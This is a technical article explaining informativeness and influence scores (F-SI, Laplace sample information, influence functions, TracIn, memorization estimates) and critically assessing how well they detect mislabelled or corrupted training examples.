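# Finding mislabelled, corrupted and adversarial training examples with informativeness scores

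## Measuring what a model learns from one example alone

A machine-learning classifier learns from a training set of examples, each of which is an input with a label, such as a photograph labelled "cat". Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the labels. Some examples are bad. The label may be wrong, the input may be damaged, or an attacker may have planted the example to change how the model behaves. Most training sets are too large for anyone to check every example by hand. An informativeness score gives each example a number for how much it tells the model, or for how much its input tells about its label. Bad examples often get extreme scores, so a person can start by checking those.

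One way to score an example is to measure how much the model changes without it. The simplest model is a mean. If nine of ten labels are 0 and one is mistakenly 1, the mean is 0.1. Removing the wrong label changes the mean to 0, a shift of 0.1, while removing one of the right labels changes it to 1/9, a shift of about 0.011. The wrong label therefore shifts the mean nine times as far as a right one does. A score based on the square of the shift is 81 times as high for the wrong label, and it can be computed without knowing which label is wrong.

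Leave-one-out compares a model trained on all examples with a model trained on all but one of them. In *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information*, Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021) used this comparison to score the unique information in each training example, meaning what a neural network learns from that example and could not have learned from the others. They derived the score in a few steps, because the natural definition from information theory takes too much computation and the obvious substitute is infinite for a network trained in the ordinary way.

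### From mutual information to a distance between weights

S is a dataset of n training examples, zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the i-th example (an input and its label), and S₋ᵢ is the dataset without that example. Training on S produces a vector of weights w. If the starting weights or the order of the examples is random, w follows a distribution p(w | S).

The tool for comparing two distributions p and q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log p(w)/q(w) over weights w drawn from p. It is zero when the distributions coincide and grows as draws from p become easier to tell apart from draws from q. With it, the information that the weights carry about zᵢ, over and above the other examples, is

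I(W; zᵢ | S₋ᵢ) = KL( p(w | S) ‖ r(w | S₋ᵢ) ).

Here r is the distribution of weights that an observer would expect if they knew the other n − 1 examples and knew that there was one more, but not which one. Formally, r averages p(w | S₋ᵢ, z′) over replacement examples z′ drawn from the same population. This quantity is called conditional pointwise mutual information.

Computing r would mean retraining for a great many replacements, and doing so again for every example in the dataset. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore put the plain leave-one-out distribution in its place and define the sample information as

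SI(zᵢ) = KL( p(w | S) ‖ p(w | S₋ᵢ) ).

They justify this as an upper bound. For any distribution q, the average of KL(p ‖ q) over possible examples zᵢ equals the average of KL(p ‖ r) plus KL(r ‖ q), and the last term cannot be negative. The bound holds only on average over zᵢ, as Harutyunyan (2023) states in the doctoral thesis *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*. The 2021 paper writes it as if it held for each example separately. It can fail for a single example when adding zᵢ leaves the distribution of weights unchanged but other replacements would have changed it. The leave-one-out divergence is then zero, while the mutual information is positive.

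The bound is also not tight. In a toy case, a linear regression on two clouds of 40 points each, the mutual information for one chosen example was about 1.3 and the leave-one-out divergence was about 3.0. This matters little for finding bad examples, because a search needs a ranking, and how far an example moved the model is a sensible thing to rank by whether or not it bounds anything. But the score is not a count of the bits that a network has memorized.

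The more serious problem is that practitioners usually fix the random seed and train once. Then p(w | S) and p(w | S₋ᵢ) each put all their mass on a single point. If the points differ, any draw from one distribution is impossible under the other, so the log ratio is infinite. Every example that changes the weights at all therefore scores infinity, and the rest score zero. Earlier work avoided this by assuming a training algorithm that injects continuous random noise at each step. Harutyunyan and colleagues object that such algorithms do not produce the best networks, so the theory would describe models that few people train.

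Their own way out leaves training alone and blurs the result. Add Gaussian noise with covariance Σ to the final weights, and the two points become two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, centred on w and w₋ᵢ. For a draw u from the cloud around w, the log ratio of the two densities is

½(u − w₋ᵢ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(u − w₋ᵢ) − ½(u − w)ᵀΣ⁻¹(u − w).

Now average over u. The right-hand term averages to d/2, where d is the number of weights. The left-hand term averages to d/2 plus half the squared distance between the centres. The d/2 cancels, which leaves

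SI_Σ(zᵢ) = ½(w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(w − w₋ᵢ).

The information-theoretic measure reduces to a squared distance between two sets of weights, where Σ determines how much each direction counts. The noise is used only in the analysis and doesn't change the deployed model.

The choice of Σ still has to come from somewhere. Equal noise in every direction would treat all weights alike, although weights in different layers differ in size and in how much the output depends on them. One principled candidate is the spread that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, itself shows as it jitters around the minimum of the loss. For a model that is linear in its weights, with a squared-error loss, that covariance solves HΣ + ΣHᵀ = (η/b)Λ, where H is the curvature of the loss, η the learning rate, b the batch size and Λ the covariance of the gradients across examples. If the gradient noise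 has the same variance s² in every direction, the solution is Σ = (ηs²/2b)H⁻¹, and the score becomes

(b/ηs²) · (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀH(w − w₋ᵢ),

so that a shift along a steep direction of the loss counts for more than the same shift along a flat one. In general, solving for Σ takes time proportional to d³, which rules it out for networks with millions of weights.

### Measuring the change in predictions instead

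Weights can move a good deal without changing what the network outputs. The version of the score that Harutyunyan and colleagues actually use in their experiments therefore looks at predictions. The same steps (leave one out, blur, take the divergence) applied to the network's output f(x; w) give the functional sample information, or F-SI:

F-SI(zᵢ) = (1/2σ²) · average over inputs x of ‖f(x; w) − f(x; w₋ᵢ)‖².

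The average is taken over the inputs in a validation set. The paper's formula for this estimate omits the square on the norm, which is in the definition and is needed to compute the score. The noise level σ multiplies every score by the same factor, so it cannot affect the ranking, and the experiments set it to 1.

To a first approximation, F-SI is the weight score with Σ set to the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to each combination of weights. Weight directions that leave the outputs unchanged contribute nothing to the sum. F-SI is also practical, since it can be computed entirely from predictions, without handling a d-by-d matrix.

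The formula uses the validation inputs but not their labels, so someone with a dirty dataset can compute F-SI without first obtaining a clean labelled set, which many other ways of valuing data require. Without those labels, however, the score measures only how far the predictions moved, not whether they improved. An example that gives the network correct information available from no other example may score as high as a mislabelled one.

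### What the score picks up in linear regression

In linear regression the leave-one-out change has an exact formula, and the formula shows where a high score comes from. Let the prediction be xᵀw and let the fit minimize squared error. With H = Σⱼxⱼxⱼᵀ, summing over all examples, the fitted weights satisfy Hw = Σⱼxⱼyⱼ. The weights fitted without example i satisfy

(H − xᵢxᵢᵀ)w₋ᵢ = Σⱼxⱼyⱼ − xᵢyᵢ.

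Write eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀw for the residual, the amount by which the full model misses the label of example i. Applying the matrix H − xᵢxᵢᵀ to w, and subtracting the equation above, gives

(H − xᵢxᵢᵀ)(w − w₋ᵢ) = xᵢeᵢ.

Move the xᵢxᵢᵀ term to the right and multiply by H⁻¹:

w − w₋ᵢ = H⁻¹xᵢ(eᵢ + a), where a = xᵢᵀ(w − w₋ᵢ).

Multiplying both sides by xᵢᵀ turns this into an equation for the single number a, namely a = hᵢ(eᵢ + a), where hᵢ = xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ. So eᵢ + a = eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), and

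w − w₋ᵢ = H⁻¹xᵢeᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

The quantity hᵢ is the leverage of the example. It depends only on the inputs, lies between 0 and 1, and is large when xᵢ is unlike the other inputs. The score therefore mixes misfit (eᵢ) with unusualness (hᵢ). With the curvature H as the weighting, as in the SGD case above, it is proportional to

eᵢ²hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)².

The fraction eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) equals yᵢ − xᵢᵀw₋ᵢ, the error on example i of a model trained without it. An unusual example pulls the fit towards itself, so its ordinary residual can be small even when its label is wrong. Dividing by 1 − hᵢ corrects for this, which is the main reason to expect a leave-one-out score to work better than the training loss. A network large enough to memorize its data drives the training loss on a wrong label towards zero, but the error it would have made without that example stays large.

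The ten labels in the opening example fit the formula. Estimating their mean is a regression in which every input equals 1, so H = 10 and every example has leverage 0.1. The wrong label has residual 0.9, so the formula gives 0.9/(10 × 0.9) = 0.1. Each right label has residual −0.1, which gives −0.1/(10 × 0.9) ≈ −0.011. The wrong label's value is 9 times as large in magnitude, and 81 times as large when squared. Since the leverages are equal, this gap comes entirely from misfit.

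The gap also depends on the wrong label being alone. With m wrong labels out of ten, the ratio of squared scores is ((10 − m)/m)². This is 81 for one wrong label, 16 for two, about 5.4 for three and 1 for five, where the score no longer separates wrong labels from correct ones. The score measures only unique information, and each wrong label provides some of the same information as the others, which lowers their scores. Errors that repeat the same pattern should therefore be harder to find than errors scattered at random.

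None of this is peculiar to neural networks. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed what statisticians now call Cook's distance:

Dᵢ = (w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀH(w − w₋ᵢ)/(ps²) = eᵢ²hᵢ/(ps²(1 − hᵢ)²),

where p is the number of coefficients and s² now stands for the estimated variance of the errors. Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge the ancestry. For a linear regression, F-SI averaged over the training inputs is Cook's distance times a constant, so the two produce the same ranking. Cook went on to give a version for predictions too, comparing the fitted value at any chosen input with and without example i. Measured against the uncertainty of the prediction, the change is never larger than it is at the example's own input.

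Cook's distance has a scale that F-SI lacks. Comparing its value with the F-distribution shows how far deleting an example moves the estimate within its confidence region. Cook suggested that in an uncomplicated analysis, each deletion should keep the estimate well inside, say, the 10% region. F-SI gives users a ranking, so they have to find a cut-off some other way.

Cook also made clear that two quite different situations can produce the same number. He opens the paper with four hypothetical data points and asks which is most likely to be critical. The studentized residual in the table is the residual divided by its standard error.

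| Studentized residual | Leverage hᵢ | p × Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 1.73 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 3.00 | 0.50 | 9 |
| 5.20 | 0.25 | 9 |

All four points have the same influence. With three coefficients and 27 observations, deleting any of them would move the estimate to the edge of its 95% confidence region. But the points with residuals of 3.00 and 5.20 look like label errors, while the other two fit fairly well and are influential because their inputs are unusual. Cook advised printing the residual, the leverage term and the combined distance side by side. Anyone looking for wrong labels with a leave-one-out score could do the same, since a high score with low leverage is much better evidence of a wrong label than one with high leverage.

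A large influence is not by itself a reason to delete a data point, as a real case in the same paper shows. In a well-known set of US employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the most influential year was 1951. It had neither the largest studentized residual (1956 did) nor the largest leverage (1962 did), so neither measure alone would have singled it out. Cook remarks that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War, which is a reason for the year to be unusual.

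An information score can leave out the misfit. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score training examples by how much more uncertain a prediction becomes when the examples are removed. They present it as an advantage that this credits examples for resolving uncertainty and not for label noise. In a Gaussian regression with a fixed noise level, the uncertainty of a prediction depends on the training inputs and not on their labels, so eᵢ does not appear in the score. Such a score may well be better for choosing which data to keep, but in that setting it would not detect a flipped label.

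### Replacing the network with a linear model

For a neural network there is no exact formula, and the honest way to get w₋ᵢ is to train again without example i. A dataset of 1,000 examples would need 1,000 further training runs. Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid them by linearizing the network, which means replacing it with its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights w₀:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)ᵀ(w − w₀).

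The result is still a complicated function of the input but a linear function of the weights. In effect it is a linear regression in which the gradient ∇f(x; w₀) serves as the input and the label minus the starting prediction serves as the target. With a squared-error loss, gradient descent on such a model has a closed-form solution at every moment of training. After time t at learning rate η, the prediction at x is

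f(x; w₀) + Θ(x, X)Θ⁻¹(I − exp(−ηtΘ))(Y − f(X; w₀)),

where X and Y collect the training inputs and labels. The matrix Θ, known as the neural tangent kernel, holds the inner products between the gradients of every pair of training examples, and Θ(x, X) holds those between x and the training set. An entry says how far a small training step on one example would move the prediction on another. Weight decay, a penalty of strength λ that here pulls the weights back towards w₀, only changes Θ to Θ + λI wherever the inverse and the exponential occur. (For the weights themselves, the formula to use is the one in the paper's appendix. The main text drops w₀ and reverses a sign.)

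To leave out an example, the method deletes its rows and columns from Θ and evaluates the formula again. This requires no training, because the gradients are those at the starting weights. Storing a full gradient for every example would take too much memory, so the method samples 2,000 weights at random from each layer and computes the inner products from those. To keep the calculation feasible, it also updates the existing inverse when it removes an example, instead of computing a new one. For n examples and k outputs, this cuts the work per example from the order of n³k³ to n²k³.

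After this, computing time depends mainly on the size of the dataset and hardly at all on the size of the network. The time to score all the examples grows roughly as the cube of n, so doubling the dataset multiplies it by about eight. Memory is the tighter limit. Θ has (nk)² entries, which is a million for 1,000 examples and one output. For CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 50,000 training images in ten classes, it would be 250 billion, or about a terabyte at four bytes each. *Laplace Sample Information* (Kaiser, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival score, calls the method extremely memory-inefficient and compares the two on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from three classes. It also says that the 2021 paper used only two-class tasks with about 1,000 examples. This is right about the order of magnitude but slightly unfair, since the 2021 paper also included a ten-digit task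 and a set of 8,200 images.

Harutyunyan and colleagues checked the linearized estimate against real retraining on two tasks, each with 1,000 training examples. One was telling handwritten 4s from 9s in the MNIST collection, and the other was telling cats from dogs in photographs. They trained with and without each example, measured the squared change, and correlated it with the estimate. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates were proportional to the measured changes, apart from a constant offset.

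| Network | Weights, no decay | Weights, λ = 1,000 | Predictions, no decay | Predictions, λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one wide hidden layer (1,024 units), from scratch | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network, from scratch | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| MNIST, same network pretrained on letters | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Cats and dogs, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
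| Cats and dogs, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The small convolutional network gives nearly useless estimates when trained from scratch, but good ones when first pretrained on images of letters. The shortcut relies on a Taylor expansion, which is accurate near the point it is taken around, and pretraining means that the weights change less during training. Very wide networks also stay close to their starting weights, because a tiny change in each of many weights is enough to fit the data. The shortcut therefore suits fine-tuning a pretrained network or training a very wide one, but is unreliable for a small network trained from scratch.

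Weight decay should help by the same logic, and Harutyunyan and colleagues say that it generally does. They do not explain one exception, ResNet-50, an image network with 50 layers. With decay, its correlation for predictions falls from 0.90 to 0.52. Influence functions, an older shortcut based on the curvature of the loss, did worse in most of these settings and ran about 30 times slower, although on the small network trained from scratch their correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.03 for linearization. Most examples in these datasets have small scores and a few have large ones, so the correlation depends heavily on those few. This makes it a suitable measure for finding suspicious examples, but a poor test of whether the examples in the middle are ranked correctly.

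*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) later extended the case for linearization to language models. It gives an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation when fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained weights. This is encouraging for scores like F-SI but not conclusive, because removing one example changes a model very slightly, and the error of even a close approximation can be larger than that change. Kaiser and colleagues are more sceptical, and argue that linearizing a whole network is a drastic intervention that can make it fragile. They found only a weak correlation between F-SI and their own score, which they attributed to the limitations of F-SI. However, they did not check either score by retraining the original network, so their comparison does not show which one is at fault.

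### The test with wrong labels

Harutyunyan and colleagues expected wrong labels to score high, reasoning that a network has to memorize peculiarities of a mislabelled example to fit it. They tested this on three tasks with 1,000 examples each: the MNIST 4s and 9s with the wide network, the cats and dogs with a pretrained ResNet-18, and a plant-disease task called iCassava, also with a pretrained ResNet-18. In each task they added 10% uniform label noise, meaning that they changed labels at random regardless of the input, and then computed F-SI for every example.

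In all three tasks, the mislabelled examples had clearly higher scores on average. The authors conclude that the measure can be used to detect outliers or corrupted examples, and they report a similar shift for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. But they present the evidence as histograms, and give no detection rate, no AUROC (the chance that a random bad example outranks a random good one) and no comparison with a detector that needs less compute, such as the training loss.

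Even with a difference in averages, a cut-off could flag many correctly labelled examples, because they outnumber mislabelled ones nine to one. Suppose, for illustration, that a cut-off catches 80 of the 100 wrong labels and also flags 5% of the 900 right ones. Then 45 of the 125 flagged examples would be correctly labelled. The histograms don't show whether F-SI does better or worse than this.

The type of noise also makes errors easier for the score to detect. A randomly flipped label usually differs from the labels of similar examples, like the single 1 among nine 0s. People who label images tend to make the same mistake on similar images, which is more like having three or five wrong labels in ten. The experiment is fair evidence that the mechanism works under favourable conditions, but it doesn't measure how many errors the score would find in a hand-labelled dataset.

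### How far the scores depend on the training run

An example's F-SI score depends on the network and its starting weights, and Harutyunyan and colleagues measured how much. On 1,000 cat and dog images, scores from ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which have quite different designs, had a correlation of about 0.45. The researchers then kept the architecture fixed to ResNet-18 and changed only the random starting weights of the final classification layer, the one part that pretraining does not supply. The resulting sets of scores had a correlation of 0.36 ± 0.07. Changing the training time made much less difference.

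The paper concludes from these figures that F-SI captures something inherent in the example. It does, but a correlation of 0.36 is weak. Squaring it suggests that one set of scores accounts for roughly 13% of the variation in another set that differs only in a random draw. Averaging over several draws should help. If the part that changes with the draw is independent between draws, the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives a correlation of about 0.85 between two averages of ten draws each. This takes ten times as much computation, which is manageable for 1,000 examples. A more relevant check would be whether mislabelled examples stay near the top from one draw to the next, since the overall correlation mostly reflects how ordinary examples change order. The paper shows some overlap between architectures among the ten highest-scoring images, but it does not include that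 check for mislabelled examples.

The wider field of data attribution, which tries to trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples, faces the same difficulty. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) found that the influence of a single example on a given prediction is often much smaller than the noise from the starting weights and the composition of batches. They found few cases where the influence was clearly larger than the noise. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) also reports that agreement between estimates and retraining drops significantly when the test removes only one example at a time. The linearized F-SI is less exposed to this noise because it has no random batches and starts both models from identical weights. The noise therefore cancels within each comparison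 and returns only when someone changes the starting weights.

Holding the randomness fixed is legitimate when the question is about one particular model. *MAGIC* (2025) notes that most attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, whereas fixing the randomness makes it possible to study how the data affected a specific model. For cleaning a dataset, the average is usually the better target because the cleaned data will be used to train a new model. *MAGIC* also points out that averaging good single-model answers over many seeds recovers the average answer, which is another reason to compute F-SI from several starting points.

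Even the average influence may hide differences between training runs. *f-INE* (2025) describes two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one training run out of ten. Their mean influence is the same. Someone who plans to retrain once should delete the first, and someone who will train many models and keep the best should delete the second, so no single number can rank the pair for both. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proposes treating the effect of removing an example as a change in the whole distribution of trained models. The derivation of F-SI began similarly, with a divergence between p(w | S) and p(w | S₋ᵢ), but then reduced each distribution to a point with noise around it to get a finite number.

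Measuring an example's effect by retraining the model without it is feasible only on a small scale. *LoRIF* (2026) used this method on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with 1,024 training sequences. For each of 50 random seeds, the experiment trained one model on all the data and 50 more that each left out one chosen sequence. All models with the same seed had the same starting weights and batch order. Measuring the effects of 50 sequences took 2,550 training runs in total.

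## Cheaper estimates from Laplace approximations and self-influence

Retraining without each example is practical if the model is small enough. Laplace sample information (LSI), which Kaiser and colleagues proposed as an alternative to F-SI, relies on this. It retrains a tiny network on top of a large frozen one and uses no linearization. Most self-influence scores avoid retraining. They use gradients from a single training run to estimate how much training on an example changes the loss on that same example.

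### A Gaussian for each set of weights

To keep the KL divergence finite, F-SI adds noise of the same fixed shape with and without the example. LSI takes the shape from the loss instead, using the Laplace approximation, which treats the loss as quadratic near its minimum. If we read the loss as a negative log-probability, with weight decay as the prior, this gives a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Its covariance Σ is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so the Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat.

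To score example i, Kaiser and colleagues train on all the examples, which gives w and Σ, and train again without example i, which gives w₋ᵢ and Σ₋ᵢ. The score is the KL divergence between the two Gaussians. For a model with d weights,

LSI(zᵢ) = ½[ tr(Σ₋ᵢ⁻¹Σ) − d + (w₋ᵢ − w)ᵀΣ₋ᵢ⁻¹(w₋ᵢ − w) + ln(det Σ₋ᵢ / det Σ) ].

(The paper's printed formula omits the second determinant.) The quadratic term is a squared distance between the two sets of weights, weighted by the curvature of the loss. The remaining terms compare the shapes of the Gaussians. The trace measures how wide the first Gaussian is relative to the second. It equals d when the shapes match, so subtracting d leaves zero. The logarithm compares the Gaussians' volumes. If both covariances are diagonal, the shape terms contribute r − 1 − ln r for each weight, where r is the weight's variance with the example divided by its variance without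 it. This is zero at r = 1 and positive everywhere else, so any change of shape raises the score.

Linear regression shows how much of the score comes from the label. Take a noise variance of s² and no weight decay. Removing example i changes the curvature from H to H − xᵢxᵢᵀ, which makes the trace d − hᵢ and the logarithm −ln(1 − hᵢ). The earlier formula for w − w₋ᵢ turns the quadratic term into eᵢ²hᵢ/(s²(1 − hᵢ)). Altogether,

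LSI(zᵢ) = ½[ eᵢ²hᵢ/(s²(1 − hᵢ)) − hᵢ − ln(1 − hᵢ) ].

Only the first term contains the label. The other two depend only on the inputs and add up to about hᵢ²/2 when the leverage is small, so they slightly raise the score of any unusual input, whether its label is right or wrong. For the ten labels with a single wrong 1, and with s² = 1, the wrong label scores about 15 times as high as a right one, compared with 81 times for the squared shift, but the ranking is the same. In a classifier, the curvature also depends on the model's predictions, so labels can indirectly affect the other two terms.

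### A diagonal Hessian and a small probe model

A full Hessian has d² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to d³. Kaiser and colleagues keep only the diagonal, which makes both proportional to d. On CIFAR-10, the resulting scores had a Spearman correlation (which compares only rankings) above 0.9 with scores from the full Hessian. They ran this check on their small network, where a full Hessian is feasible, so it doesn't show that the diagonal is good enough for a large one.

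Using a small probe model saves more computation. For image tasks, they pass every image once through a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and keep the features it computes just before its final layer. They retrain only a network with one hidden layer, which takes these features as inputs. Scoring all of CIFAR-10 this way took about 18 hours on one H100 processor, or 1.3 seconds per image. They estimate that the speed-up is at least 1,000-fold. The order of the scores also settles after a short warm-up, long before training ends, so stopping each run early could save more time.

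To test whether the probe is a fair substitute, they took 400 CIFAR-10 images and retrained every layer of a small convolutional network without each image in turn. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the scores from all of that network's weights. This is a good result, but the network had only three convolutional layers, so it was too small to need a probe. The correlation is unknown for the large networks where a probe is needed.

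A probe on frozen features cannot distinguish two images that the frozen network maps to the same features, even if their pixels differ. Damage that the frozen network filters out therefore cannot affect the score, nor can anything the earlier layers would have learned if the whole network had been trained.

A more serious failure occurs when the frozen network has already learned the suspect labels. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found this when they tried to speed up their own score, which measures how much training on an example raises the chance that a network classifies it correctly. They trained a ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, froze it, and retrained only a linear final layer on random subsets of the data, which cut the training time by a factor of 720. But only 38 examples then scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole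 network. The frozen layers had already placed the odd examples close to other members of their labelled class, so a new final layer could predict their labels without training on them.

The CIFAR-10 tests of LSI avoid this problem because the ResNet-18 learned ImageNet's labels, not CIFAR-10's. The tests on Imagenette and Imagewoof may not avoid it, because both are subsets of ImageNet. A red car labelled "radio" still got a high score in Imagenette, so the method does not fail completely there. Even so, a probe for finding wrong labels should use features from a network that has not trained on those labels.

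### How LSI responds to wrong labels

Kaiser and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in a set of children's chest X-rays labelled as normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia. In both datasets, the mislabelled examples scored substantially higher on average, and some scored higher than every correctly labelled one. Someone checking examples from the highest score down would therefore find only mislabelled ones at first. The paper shows histograms but gives no detection rate or AUROC, so it is unclear how many they would find before reaching a correctly labelled example.

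Kaiser and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on CIFAR-10N, a set of new labels that people gave to the CIFAR-10 images. They took the majority label for each image and compared the scores of correctly and incorrectly labelled images. The incorrectly labelled images again scored higher, but the gap was smaller than with random flips. Their explanation is that a person may mistake a brown dog on grass for a deer but is unlikely to mistake it for an aeroplane, and "deer" contradicts the image less. In the regression formula, this would mean a smaller residual. Repeated mistakes on similar images could also narrow the gap, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Either way, random flips make LSI look better than it would be on a dataset labelled by people.

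The scores also depend on dataset size. With a fifth of CIFAR-10, they were about ten times as high. The regression formula predicts such a rise because each example has about five times the leverage, which multiplies the label term by about five and the shape terms by about 25. A cut-off chosen on one dataset will therefore not carry over to a dataset of a different size.

### Influence functions

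Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought an older statistical tool to machine learning. Let g be the gradient of the loss on example i at the trained weights, and let H be the Hessian of the total loss. At a minimum the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, so without example i the rest sum to −g. The weights have to shift until the sum is zero again. To first order, a shift of Δ adds HΔ to the gradient, so Δ = H⁻¹g. The loss on example i then rises by about gᵀΔ, which gives

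self-influence(zᵢ) = gᵀH⁻¹g.

(Koh and Liang use the average loss, so their version has a factor of 1/n. Some papers also put a minus sign in front, in which case the suspicious examples are the most negative.)

For logistic regression, this score is (1 − p)² · xᵀH⁻¹x, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. A wrong label raises the score through the first factor, which is 0.0025 for a right label with p = 0.95 and 0.9025, or 361 times as much, for a wrong label with p = 0.05. The second factor measures how unusual the input is, as leverage does.

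In linear regression the score is eᵢ²hᵢ, which is Cook's distance without its constant or the division by (1 − hᵢ)², so it doesn't correct for an unusual example's pull on the fit. Once a network has memorized a wrong label, p is close to 1 and g is close to 0. Self-influence computed at the end of training can therefore share the main weakness of the training loss.

The method's first test for wrong labels avoided this problem because it used logistic regression, which could not easily memorize its data. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels on 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam. They simulated a person who checks the most suspicious emails first and corrects any wrong labels. Over 40 repeats with different flips, this simulated person found the errors sooner when the emails were ordered by self-influence than when they were ordered by training loss or at random.

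H⁻¹ is difficult to compute for a network. Koh and Liang iteratively approximate its product with a given gradient, without forming the matrix itself. To explain a single prediction, they need only one such product, which they can reuse for every training example. Self-influence needs a separate product for each training example, because each has its own gradient.

### Adding up gradients over training

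Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, dispense with the Hessian. Their method, TracIn, looks at what the example did during training. A step of SGD on example i with learning rate η moves the weights by −ηg, which lowers the loss on that example by about η‖g‖². Adding this up over every step would mean replaying the whole run, so the practical version uses k saved checkpoints:

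TracIn(zᵢ) = η₁‖g₁‖² + … + ηₖ‖gₖ‖²,

where gⱼ is the gradient on the example at checkpoint j.

Early in training, a network mostly learns patterns that many examples share. These patterns help it predict correct labels, so the gradient of a correctly labelled example shrinks even when the network is training on other examples. The gradient of a mislabelled example stays large until the network memorizes the label, because the shared patterns contradict it. The sum includes these large early gradients even if the example's final gradient is close to zero.

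Garima and colleagues tested TracIn on CIFAR-10 with a 56-layer network. They changed 10% of the labels, each to the wrong class that a trained model thought most likely. This input-dependent label noise is harder to detect than random flips. The network still reached 99.6% accuracy on the corrupted training set, so it had memorized nearly all the errors. Over 80% of the wrong labels were in the top 20% of the TracIn ranking, compared with under 50% for influence functions. A person checking the 10,000 top-ranked images would find a little over 4,000 of the 5,000 errors, and more than half of the images checked would be correctly labelled.

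The comparison is somewhat unfair to influence functions. Both methods used only the last layer, but TracIn used checkpoints from epoch 30 onwards, while influence functions used the final weights, after the network had fitted the wrong labels. This difference in timing may explain more of the gap than the formula does. It may also explain why TracIn works with the last layer alone while the frozen-feature shortcut of Feldman and Zhang fails, because at TracIn's earlier checkpoints the features have not yet adapted to the wrong labels.

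Ignoring bias terms, the squared gradient for the last layer is the squared error in the predicted probabilities multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector. In this form, TracIn is close to a record of how badly the network predicted each label at various points in training. Garima and colleagues got similar results when they gave every checkpoint the same weight. The choice of checkpoints matters more. They found more mislabelled deer and frogs with the checkpoint from the 30th epoch and more mislabelled trucks with the one from the 150th, presumably because the network learns different classes at different times.

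TracIn gives only an approximate account of what happened in training. The exact version assumes that each step uses a single example and plain SGD, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that relying on a few checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. Using checkpoints seems to be only a minor problem for finding errors, since on the MNIST digits, using every training step found mislabelled examples only slightly faster.

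TracIn also scores repeated errors differently from leave-one-out. Two copies of an image with the same wrong label have little unique information, but TracIn can give both a high score because both had large gradients early in training. This helps when errors come in small clusters. But if an error is common enough for the network to learn it as a pattern, the gradients shrink early and TracIn will miss it too.

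### Memorization estimates

Feldman and Zhang measure self-influence directly. Their memorization score is

mem(i) = P(network predicts yᵢ for xᵢ, trained with example i) − P(the same, trained without it),

where the probabilities are over random starting weights and other randomness in training. A network that has not seen a mislabelled image will usually predict its true class, so the second probability is near zero. After training on the image, the network memorizes the wrong label, so the first is near one. An ordinary image gets the right answer either way and scores about zero.

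Measuring this one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the data. Each image is in the training set of about 2,800 networks and missing from about 1,200, and comparing the two groups gives its score. The same 4,000 networks are used to score every image. The statistical error on each score is at most about 0.02, although the estimate strictly applies to a dataset 70% as large.

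Because the score averages over so many runs, it hardly depends on chance. Two independent sets of 2,000 networks gave nearly the same memorized examples, whereas F-SI scores change a good deal with the random starting weights. The method requires thousands of full training runs, so it is more useful as a reference for checking faster methods than as a tool for everyday cleaning. Feldman and Zhang published their values for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet for use as such a reference. About 32% of ImageNet examples score 0.3 or more, and many of these are unusual rather than mislabelled, so a high value does not prove that a label is wrong.

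### Do influence functions predict retraining?

Influence functions are meant to predict the effect of retraining without a given example. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared these predictions with actual retraining and found that the predictions get worse as networks grow. Basu, Pope and Feizi chose a test image, took the 40 training images with the most estimated influence on it, and retrained without each one. On MNIST, with weight decay and the test image that had the highest loss, the correlation between the estimated and actual effects was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 weights, 0.49 for ResNet-18 and 0.24 for ResNet-50. On ImageNet it was below 0.15.

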